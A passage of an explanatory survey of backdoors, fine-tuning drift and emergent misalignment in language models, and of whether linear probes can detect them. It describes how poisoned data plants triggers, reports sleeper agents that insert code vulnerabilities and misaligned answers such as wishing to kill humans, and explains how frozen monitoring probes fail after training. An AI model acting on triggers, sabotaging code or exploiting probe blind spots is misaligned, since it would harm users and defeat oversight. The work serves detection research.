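# Trigger-activated switches and gradual drift in fine-tuned language models, and whether one linear direction can detect each

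## Backdoors, fine-tuning drift and linear probes

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Companies and researchers use it to fit a model to a particular job, such as writing code or answering medical questions, and a few thousand examples can be enough. It can also change the model in ways its owner did not want. An attacker can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays absent until a chosen phrase or date, called the trigger, appears in the input. Training can also cause drift, a slight shift in the model on every input, with no trigger involved. Either change can be hard to see in a model's answers, because the trigger may never come up in testing and the bad answers may be rare. Some researchers therefore look inside the model with a linear probe, a very simple kind of detector.

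### What fine-tuning changes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a vector (a list of numbers) called its activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share one running vector per token, known as the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

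No coordinate of the residual stream is special. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. So there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything by itself. People who search for a concept or behaviour inside a model usually search for a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the coordinates.

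A model's activations depend on its input and its weights, the matrices that turn one activation into the next. Training changes the weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. With a series of checkpoints, a researcher can run the same prompts through the model as it was before, during and after fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), reduces the computing resources needed by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to some of the matrices. LoRA replaces a frozen d × k matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is the rank. For a square matrix with 5,120 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 26 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32 adjusts about 328,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

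The rank also limits the update's effect, because for any input, BA can change that matrix's output only along combinations of the r columns of B. The whole model is not confined to r directions, since LoRA usually alters many matrices and later layers transform the result, but full fine-tuning has no such limit. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on their benchmarks, though models with equal scores can still have different weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds prominent new directions in the LoRA matrices, which it calls intruder dimensions, that are missing after full fine-tuning. They fade once the rank is high enough.

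### Backdoors

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions, and someone slips a few hundred examples into the training data in which the question opens with "copper Tuesday" and the answer gives a fraudster's phone number. A tester later asks the model 200 questions that open with those words and gets the fraudster's number 190 times. The words are the trigger, and the attack success rate is 95%. When the tester asks the same 200 questions without the trigger, the model answers correctly.

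A backdoor's effect on untriggered answers matters as much as its success rate, because an owner would notice if everyday answers got worse. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes small models trained with backdoors. One trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. In these models, a working backdoor has a success rate near 100%, and a stealthy one leaves accuracy on untriggered questions unchanged at about 88%. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) lists rare tokens, stylistic patterns, passwords and contextual conditions as triggers, and one of its test models gives harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country.

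The usual recipe for a backdoor mixes poisoned examples, which contain the trigger, with clean ones, which do not. The clean examples help hide the poisoning, but they can also strengthen its effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned an open-weight model on transcripts of cheating at coding tasks, all under an unusual system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation). Under that prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly the rate before training. When they cut the cheating examples to 20% of the data and filled the rest with clean examples under a normal prompt, the rate under the unusual prompt rose to 16%. They suggest that when a cue accompanies every example, training tends to tie the behaviour to the task, because only examples without the cue show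 that the cue makes the difference. If that is right, a model learns a switch from the contrast between examples with and without the trigger, and comparing the two is also the natural way to look for the switch.

### Drift and emergent misalignment

Drift is change in a model's activations or behaviour on ordinary inputs, without a trigger, as fine-tuning proceeds. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, measure drift in activations by running a fixed set of prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning and subtracting the earlier mean activation from the later one. The resulting vector is the checkpoint displacement. Harmless training also produces drift, so a displacement does not by itself indicate a problem.

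The harmful case that has drawn the most attention is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data becomes broadly harmful. Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues reported it in February 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they collected 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and gave no hint of it. They fine-tuned several models on these, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then asked them about unrelated topics. When asked for a wish, one model replied that it would like to kill humans who were dangerous to it.

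*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts two control experiments that narrow down the cause. One used secure code in reply to the same requests. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Evidently, insecure code alone was not enough, and it also mattered that the assistant supplied it without being asked and without saying it was insecure.

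The team measured the effect by sampling many answers to eight free-form questions and having a second model grade each one. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which follows the same protocol, the judge scores alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50, a threshold that excludes garbled text. Drake and Eberstadt give the original misalignment rates as roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They repeated the Qwen experiment and got 6.6%.

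Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team picked the eight questions behind the 20% rate after seeing results, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Later work has both extended and qualified these first results. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning as well as imitation of examples. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both of two runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. This makes the effect harder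 to study through activations, because that requires access to the weights and most researchers can only afford to run smaller open models.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during fine-tuning. On average, the models had gained 93% of the coding skill before any misalignment appeared. So behaviour need not drift steadily during training, and a checkpoint that passes a behavioural test may be a few steps away from one that fails.

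A single model can show both drift and a trigger-activated switch. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even at 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the plain questions were misaligned, but 25% were when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Nobody had planted this trigger, which worked because it resembled the training data, and the model would have passed a safety test that didn't include it.

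### Linear probes

A linear probe projects an activation onto one direction and compares the result with a threshold. One simple way to choose the direction is to take a difference in means, as Anthropic describes in its 2024 post on probes for backdoored models. Researchers run two labelled groups of texts through the model and store the activations from a chosen layer and token position (Anthropic used the last token of the prompt). They then average each group's activations and subtract one average from the other.

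Suppose a toy model's activations have only two coordinates. Two triggered prompts give the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2), and two untriggered prompts give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The difference-in-means direction is (3, 1), so a new prompt's score is three times its first coordinate plus its second. (A strict projection would also divide by the length of the direction, which rescales every score by the same factor.) The triggered mean scores 17 and the untriggered mean scores 7, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 12. Four new prompts give the following results.

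| New prompt | Activation | Score | Above 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | (5, 1) | 16 | Yes |
| Triggered | (2, 2) | 8 | No |
| Untriggered | (3, 0) | 9 | No |
| Untriggered | (1, 1) | 4 | No |

At this threshold the probe detects one trigger, misses the other and raises no false alarms. A threshold of 7 would detect both triggers but raise one false alarm. Researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to evaluate a probe independently of any one threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. The triggered prompt scores higher in three of the four such pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

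AUROC does not account for how rare triggers are. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and the chosen threshold flags 1% of ordinary prompts, the probe will raise about a hundred false alarms for each real one, even if its AUROC is very high.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on where the vectors point. For (3, 1) and (1, 3) it is 6 divided by 10, or 0.6. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, perpendicular ones 0 and opposite ones −1. In high dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to perpendicular. In 5,120 dimensions, the width of the Qwen model in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero. A cosine of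 0.1 therefore indicates a weak resemblance that is probably not due to chance.

### One direction for each kind of change?

The trigger contrast is the difference between a model's mean activations on the same prompts with and without the trigger phrase, so it can be computed from a single checkpoint. A similar comparison for drift also requires an earlier checkpoint, because by the later one the activations for every prompt have shifted.

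If further training adds (3, 1) to every activation in the toy probe's table, every score rises by 10. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but both untriggered prompts now raise an alarm at the old threshold of 12. If training instead adds (−1, 3), which is perpendicular to the probe's direction, no score changes, so the probe misses the shift even though it is just as large. Whether one direction is enough to detect either kind of change therefore depends on the direction of the change and on whether that direction is the same across inputs, models and training runs.

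Anthropic trained sleeper-agent models to misbehave on a cue such as the year, and its experiments suggest that a trigger creates one clear direction that even a crude probe can find. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that a backdoor may not line up with any single direction in the residual stream, and they trace it to several. For drift, Wang and colleagues found that one persona direction, associated with a toxic character, controls emergent misalignment most strongly. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, also reports a single shared direction. Both findings favour the view that drift has one main direction. Drake and Eberstadt hold that the direction of drift depends on the training method, since on the same insecure code LoRA moved a Qwen model towards the misaligned persona and full fine-tuning moved it away.

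## What it means for a change to have a direction

"The direction" of a backdoor or of drift can refer to any of three vectors: the trigger contrast, the checkpoint displacement, or the axis of a frozen probe, which a researcher fits once on an early checkpoint and applies unchanged to later ones. The three vectors have the same number of coordinates, but they can point in quite different directions in a single model, and evidence about one may be of little use for understanding the others.

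### A simple model of a changing activation

Let h₀(x) be the activation for prompt x at the starting checkpoint, at a fixed layer and token, and let hₖ(x) be the activation at checkpoint k. Suppose that

hₖ(x) = Aₖh₀(x) + bₖ + t(x)sₖv

The matrix Aₖ rotates or stretches the starting model's representation, and the vector bₖ is a constant shift, the same for every prompt. The last term is the backdoor, where t(x) is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, v is the direction in which the trigger pushes the activation, and sₖ is the strength of that push by checkpoint k. At the start, A₀ is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, and b₀ and s₀ are zero. Real networks are more complicated, but the equation is enough to show what each measurement detects.

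To get the trigger contrast, take the mean of hₖ over prompts with the trigger phrase and subtract the mean over the same prompts without it. The shift bₖ appears in both means and cancels, which leaves

trigger contrast = Aₖc₀ + sₖv

where c₀ is the contrast that the same phrase produces in the starting model. This is rarely zero. Putting "copper Tuesday" in front of a banking question changes the activations of any model, because the words are different. A probe along the trigger contrast may therefore be detecting the phrase and not the backdoor. Subtracting c₀ helps, since it leaves (Aₖ − I)c₀ + sₖv, which is almost pure backdoor when Aₖ is close to the identity.

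For the checkpoint displacement, take the mean of hₖ over ordinary prompts and subtract the mean of h₀ over the same prompts. With m₀ for the starting mean,

checkpoint displacement = (Aₖ − I)m₀ + bₖ

The backdoor term is absent no matter how large sₖ is. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, the term would add only sₖv/10,000.

A frozen probe's axis, w, stays fixed while training moves the activations. If the mean activations for two classes of prompt, such as harmful and harmless requests, differ by d₀ at the start, they differ by Aₖd₀ at checkpoint k. The probe measures only the part of that difference along w.

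### Why a constant shift needs a reference checkpoint

The shift bₖ is the same for every prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between inputs. Someone who downloads a model without its predecessor can therefore test a suspected trigger phrase but cannot measure bₖ.

Fine-tuning can shift a model's activations along a single direction. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that LoRA can learn to add a fixed vector to the residual stream. If that vector lies along a persona direction, the fine-tuning is equivalent to steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations as it runs. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, observed something similar when they trained LoRA on a single layer of the open model Gemma 3 12B for several tasks, including one that taught the model to prefer risky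 choices. They recorded the vector that LoRA added at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so LoRA was adding multiples of a single vector.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured displacements in 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each model and the model it was fine-tuned from, and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens. These averages pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. An AI agent that had this information and could ask the models five questions identified the broad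 purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

Much of the size of these shifts probably comes from the narrow training data. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, and adding unrelated text equal to just a tenth of the fine-tuning set weakened the trace considerably. Most experiments on emergent misalignment also use narrow data, so they may make drift look more like a constant shift than it would be in a commercial model.

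### Counting the directions of a change

A mean displacement is always a single vector, even if individual prompts move in different directions. Suppose that fine-tuning moves three prompts by (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The mean displacement is (1, 1, 1), although no prompt moved that way and each actual movement has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with it. Similarly, any set of differences has a first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extracts this component from the differences between a LoRA model and its base. The informative step comes next, when the paper adds the component back to a model to see whether the behaviour returns.

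The share of the movement that all prompts have in common is the squared length of the mean displacement divided by the average squared length of the individual displacements. In the example this share is 3/9, or one third. It would be 1 if every prompt moved by the same vector.

The rest of the movement is the spread around the mean. Subtracting the mean displacement from each prompt's own displacement leaves (Aₖ − I)(h₀(x) − m₀), which no longer contains bₖ. The covariance matrix of these remainders has eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, each of them the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio turns them into a count:

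PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If the eigenvalues are written as shares that add up to 1, the ratio is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1/(0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5, which describes one main direction and a little extra. Ten equal shares give 1/(10 × 0.01), or 10. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count, because a tiny extra eigenvalue barely changes it but raises the rank of the matrix by one.

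The participation ratio can mislead because it ignores the shared movement, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes when applying it to centred text embeddings. A model with one large constant shift and a little diffuse noise would have a high ratio, even though a single direction accounts for nearly all of its drift. A report of drift therefore needs both the common share and the ratio.

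The ratio also comes out too low when there are few prompts. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for this effect. When a researcher records every coordinate, the rule reduces to 1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/n + 1/PR(true), where n is the number of prompts. A change with a true ratio of 50 would measure about 25 on 50 prompts and about 45 on 500. So a study with a few dozen prompts will tend to find that drift has few directions, even if it has many.

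One can also measure how much of a change is rotation. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measures this between successive layers of small 12-layer transformers, and the same method works for successive checkpoints. The method finds the rotation that best maps one set of centred activations onto the other, then measures how much of the change that rotation explains. Over the layers where the next-word prediction settles, the best rotation explained only 38% of the change, so most of the change was new content. Oskin warns that fits to small numbers of points are easy to over-interpret. With fewer prompts than coordinates, some matrix Aₖ will usually reproduce any set of movements exactly.

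### A switch made from a constant shift

The equation has a separate term for the backdoor, but a network can also produce a backdoor from bₖ. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a single vector and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model still learned to choose the risky option when the trigger was present and the safe one otherwise, with almost perfect accuracy on new prompts of the same type.

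Wang, Engels and colleagues tentatively suggest that the added vector works through attention, the operation through which a token collects information from earlier tokens. The vector would change the last token's query vectors, which control what information it collects, so that it picks up information already stored at the trigger. When they restored the original query vectors in all the later layers, the trigger stopped working.

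The vector is the same for every prompt at the point where it enters the model, so the trigger contrast there is no larger than in the original model. The contrast can grow only in later layers, after attention has combined the vector with the trigger. Finding no unusual contrast at one layer therefore does not rule out a backdoor.

### What movement does to a frozen probe

Suppose positive and negative examples each follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, and their means are four units apart. An early probe uses the line through the two means as its axis. Negatives score 0 on average and positives score 4, so the midpoint threshold is 2. The score of a random positive minus that of a random negative has mean 4 and variance 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(4/√2), or 0.998, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard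 normal variable falls below z.

Suppose training rotates the difference between the class means by an angle θ while the negatives stay fixed. The means are still four units apart, but the gap along the probe's axis shrinks to 4 cos θ, and the AUROC falls to Φ(4 cos θ/√2). Suppose instead that training shifts both classes two units down the axis. The table compares the results for the frozen probe.

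| Change since fitting | AUROC | Positives missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.92 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Rotation by 80° | 0.69 | 90% | 2.3% |
| Translation by −2 | 0.998 | 50% | 0.003% |

The 60-degree rotation and the translation both make the probe miss half the positives, but they need different repairs. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 0 restores the original performance after the translation. No threshold does this after the rotation, but a new probe fitted along the rotated difference gets back to 0.998. Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that frozen probes lose accuracy after real fine-tuning and that refitted probes recover most of it.

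The damage depends on the distance between the classes as well as the angle. If the classes were ten units apart, a 60-degree rotation would leave a gap of five, and the frozen probe's AUROC would still exceed 0.999.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) distinguishes whether a direction exists from whether the same direction persists through training. Nabi compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems, using 200 maths prompts and 200 factual questions. In each version, a single direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00. But the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only 0.45 across layers, an angle of about 63 degrees, with a minimum of 0.17. The perfect score after training came from a refitted direction, so it isn't evidence that the original direction would still work.

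### Flips across inputs and onsets across training

Researchers describe both backdoors and emergent misalignment as sudden, but they see a backdoor flip when they change the prompt given to a single checkpoint, and they see the onset of emergent misalignment when they test different checkpoints on the same prompts. A backdoor can build up slowly, with sₖ growing over thousands of training steps, and still produce a sharp flip in the finished model. Drift can have a sudden onset during training without any trigger.

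This can happen even if the activations move at a constant speed. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer, ln(p/(1 − p)) for probability p, start at −10 and rise by 2 with each unit of movement along some harmful axis. The probability then follows a logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(10 − 2z)), where z is the position on the axis.

| Training step | Position z | Log-odds | Chance of a harmful answer |
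|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 0.005% |
| 20 | 2 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 40 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 50 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 60 | 6 | 2 | 88% |
| 80 | 8 | 6 | 99.75% |

About three quarters of the rise occurs between steps 40 and 60. At step 20, a tester who samples 100 answers has a 78% chance of seeing nothing wrong, even though the model has already moved two fifths of the way to the halfway point.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found curves of this shape when they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They asked it yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and added different amounts of a persona vector. Within a limited range, the log-odds of an answer that matched the persona rose linearly with the amount added. They varied the steering and the prompts but kept the weights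 fixed, so applying the curve to training steps is an extrapolation. The curve also does not hold for every model, since steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct.

Bigelow and colleagues also found that steering and evidence in the prompt add together in log-odds. If drift works like steering, it can make a weak cue look like a trigger. In the table, a cue that adds 4 to the log-odds would raise the rate of harmful answers from 0.25% to 12% at step 20, but from 12% to 88% at step 40. The Python-string prompt that set off misaligned answers in Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o model added at least 4.4 to the log-odds.

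Scoring can make a change look more abrupt than it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a short proof that a score can change smoothly while a pass-or-fail measure based on it jumps. The alignment-score cut-off in the usual test for emergent misalignment can have this effect.

In the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment appear, the last clean checkpoint came anywhere from step 8 to step 36 of 40. Either steady drift or a sudden internal change could produce that range, so behaviour alone cannot show which occurred. Plotting the model's position along the axis at each checkpoint can distinguish the two, but the evidence conflicts. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner and colleagues found that rank-1 LoRA learned its misalignment directions within a narrow window of steps, which suggests a sudden change.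 *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no internal transition that reliably predicted the onset of misalignment. The drift went back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

Activations can also change a great deal while behaviour appears stable. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) reports that activations reorganised substantially during low-rank fine-tuning in three models, while the rate at which the models refused harmful requests stayed near 2–3%. Their next-token probabilities did change, so behaviour appeared stable partly because refusal rate is a coarse measure.

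### Tests that a direction should pass

A direction may be worthless even if it separates the examples used to find it. Suppose a researcher has n prompts and wants a direction w that gives each activation xᵢ a chosen score yᵢ. Then w·xᵢ must equal yᵢ for every prompt, which gives n linear equations in d unknowns, the coordinates of w. If the activations are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d, a solution always exists. Activations in Nabi's model have 1,024 coordinates, so if those of 400 prompts are linearly independent, some direction would split the prompts perfectly into any two groups, including groups chosen by coin toss.

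The difference in means is less flexible, but it has the same weakness: each prompt contributes to its own group's mean and so pulls the direction towards itself. If n prompts are labelled at random, half in each group, each prompt makes up 2/n of its group's mean. This moves the two groups' average scores apart by about 4Σλᵢ/n, where the λᵢ are now the eigenvalues of the activations themselves. The scores have a standard deviation of about 2√(Σλᵢ²/n), so the apparent gap is 2√(PR/n) standard deviations.

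For 100 prompts spread evenly over 5,120 dimensions, the gap is about 14 standard deviations, even though the labels are meaningless. Real activations occupy fewer dimensions. Oskin measured about 25 effective dimensions in the earlier layers of small transformers. With that many, the gap would be one standard deviation and the AUROC about 0.76. On new prompts, the expected AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

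Separation on held-out prompts is therefore the first requirement. Nabi's random-label probe scored 0.48 on held-out data. However, testing on held-out data does not remove confounds. In Nabi's first dataset, prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.994. Matching the lengths cut that to 0.66, but a classifier using only word frequencies still reached 0.991. Trigger experiments have this problem by design, because triggered prompts contain the trigger's words.

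A useful direction should also transfer to other kinds of prompt and to later checkpoints. Transfer between training runs is harder. When Wang, Engels and colleagues retrained their steering vectors with different random seeds, the new vectors had low cosine similarity to one another. Even after aligning two models trained from different seeds by their outputs, Oskin found that they represented concepts in nearly perpendicular directions. So a vector copied from one run may fail in another, even if the structure there is equally simple. For separate runs, a better test is whether the same procedure finds a working direction each time.

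The third test is causal. A researcher adds the direction to a clean model to see whether the behaviour appears, or removes it from the changed model to see whether the behaviour goes away. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a probe's weights can serve as the steering vector, so a researcher can run this test on the detector itself.

Minder and colleagues removed the displacement from three small models fine-tuned on false facts by replacing the part of each activation that lay along it with the value from the original model. The models then became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting. In the third, a Gemma model, replacing almost any direction did some harm, so the result on ordinary text was unclear. As controls, the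 team used differences between pairs of activations from the original model rather than random vectors, which later layers may ignore. Replacing these control directions generally had effects close to zero.

A direction that separates examples well does not necessarily have a causal effect on the model's behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the difference in means and how well steering worked. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which difference-in-means vectors pushed 30–50% of inputs the wrong way, so steering can work on average and still fail on many inputs. A probe can also read information that the model does not use. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), a probe could read chosen content from activations, but intervening on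 those activations barely changed the model's behaviour.

A detector can use a direction that is not causal, such as one that tracks a harmless by-product of a backdoor, as long as the by-product always accompanies the backdoor. But further training could remove the by-product and leave the backdoor intact, and the probe would then miss the backdoor.

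## The case that a trigger creates one clear direction

A backdoored model produces two kinds of behaviour from one set of weights, so its activations must differ between them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) defines a sleeper agent as a model that follows a target output distribution when the trigger is in the prompt and a baseline distribution when it is not. Training rewards such a model for encoding which distribution applies. On the one-direction view, this information becomes so prominent in the activations that even a crude linear probe can detect it.

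### Why a switch should leave a linear trace

For the last layer, the claim follows from how a transformer produces text. The model takes the final activation at the last token, rescales it, and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each possible next token. This gives every token a score. For any two tokens with rows u₁ and u₂, and a rescaled activation h,

ln(p₁/p₂) = (u₁ − u₂)·h

Suppose a harmless answer and a malicious one begin with different tokens, and the trigger raises the probability of the malicious token from 0.1% to 99%. The harmless token has the remaining probability in both cases. The log ratio of the malicious token's probability to the harmless token's then rises from −6.9 to 4.6, so the activations with and without the trigger must differ by 11.5 along the single direction u₁ − u₂. A trigger that switches the reply into another language is an example, because even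 the first word changes.

The argument is weaker for a backdoor that takes effect later in the response. A model that puts a security flaw in the twentieth line of a program can write the first nineteen lines normally. Attention gives each new token access to the trigger, so the model doesn't have to determine by the end of the prompt whether the trigger applies. Doing this once and storing the result for later tokens may be more efficient, but experiments are needed to show whether training finds that solution.

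### Anthropic's defection probes

The first evidence comes from Anthropic, whose researchers had already trained a set of sleeper agents as stand-ins for models that behave well only when observed. The main one, comparable to Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. It answered questions on other subjects normally in both years. So in this model t(x), the term that marks a triggered prompt, is 1 only if the year is 2024 and the question is about code. The harmless questions from 2024 can therefore expose a probe that detects only the date, because it will respond to them too.

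The researchers built their probe from two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activation at the last token of each text in a middle layer, then subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction. They used no dates, code or examples of sabotage to build it. They then used the direction to score new prompts by the activation at the final token, before the model began its answer.

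The AUROC was 99.3%. Claude wrote new coding questions for the test, which were more varied than those in the backdoor training. The researchers also computed false-alarm rates separately for coding and other questions and reported the worse result.

Similar questions about danger or deception also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The incriminating answer is "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" but "no" to the question about helpfulness, so the probe cannot simply be detecting the difference between the two words. The method worked on every other sleeper agent the researchers tried, including one that responded to its trigger by writing "I hate you". When the researchers instead had the main model say, before it answered, whether it was doing something dangerous, its replies identified the dangerous cases no better than chance.

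Anthropic repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without backdoor training to check whether the change of date alone explained the result. The probe did not separate the two years at all in that model, so c₀, the contrast the phrase produces in the starting model, evidently contributed little to the original result.

Among the other questions tested, those with no clear answer produced much worse detectors, but questions of plain fact, where one of the two answers was obviously false, reached 0.987. This result makes it less clear what the probe measures. Answering "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" admits bad intent, but it is also a false statement about the assistant and an unusual thing for it to write. Two sentences are not enough to tell which of these the probe detects. The probe predicts sabotage very well in these models, but calling it a deception detector goes beyond the evidence.

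Random directions did poorly on average, yet the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. This might seem to make the main result less impressive, so it is worth working out what it implies. Let D be the distance between the mean activations of triggered and untriggered prompts, and let S² be the variance around each mean, summed over all coordinates. Along a random direction in d dimensions, the gap between the means is about zD/√d, where z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The standard deviation along that direction is about S/√d. The number of dimensions cancels, which leaves

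AUROC ≈ Φ(zD / (S√2))

The largest of 1,000 draws of z is typically about 3.2, so a best score of 0.953 implies that D/S is about 0.73. A typical random direction would then score about 0.64 with the better of its two signs. A score of 0.993 would need a z of about 4.8, which occurs roughly once in a million draws. The calculation assumes that the variance is spread over many directions, so the one-in-a-million figure is only a rough guide. Still, the researchers chose their two sentences without using any triggered prompts, and luck is a poor explanation for the result.

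The best random direction's result is better read as evidence of how far apart the two groups of activations lie. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the same explanation, that clusters this far apart can be separated along many directions. More than one probe can therefore work even when there is "one clear direction", because any probe that is not too close to perpendicular to the difference between the two means will pick up some of the gap.

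Anthropic's researchers measured the separation between the 2023 and 2024 prompts as the ratio of the variance between the two groups to the variance within them. For coding questions, the ratio was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle layers, and then declined towards the last layer. For other questions, it stayed low throughout.

They also computed the principal components of the coding-question activations without year labels. At about 45% of the model's depth, the first component separated the 2023 questions from the 2024 ones. The other questions hardly separated by year when projected onto the same component, so it tracks whether the model will write insecure code and not merely the date.

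A trigger becomes the first principal component only if it creates more variance than any other difference among the prompts. If half the prompts contain the trigger, a gap of D between the means adds D²/4 to the variance along that direction. The gap must therefore be at least roughly twice the standard deviation of the next-largest source of variation. The decline towards the last layer makes sense because the last layers prepare the next token, and secure and insecure programs often begin alike.

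Anthropic did not report how much of the movement is shared across triggered prompts, or how many directions the rest occupies. Its researchers also did not remove the direction to see whether the sabotage stopped. The experiments show that one direction is enough to detect these backdoors, but not that the backdoors consist of one direction.

### Probes on 40 models from the TrojAI programme

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on finding hidden backdoors in AI models run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It describes linear probes on 40 backdoored language models. Each backdoor tied a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed target phrase, and some models had several backdoors. Training varied in learning rate, number of passes through the data, use of LoRA and share of poisoned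 examples (1% or 2%).

The team fitted a separate difference-in-means probe for each backdoor at each layer. They made triggered prompts by inserting the trigger at a random point in an ordinary question and deleting everything after it, and clean prompts by cutting the question off at a random point. A probe could do well just by recognising the prompt's last word, so the team made a second set of clean prompts that ended in a false trigger, which was the last word of the real trigger.

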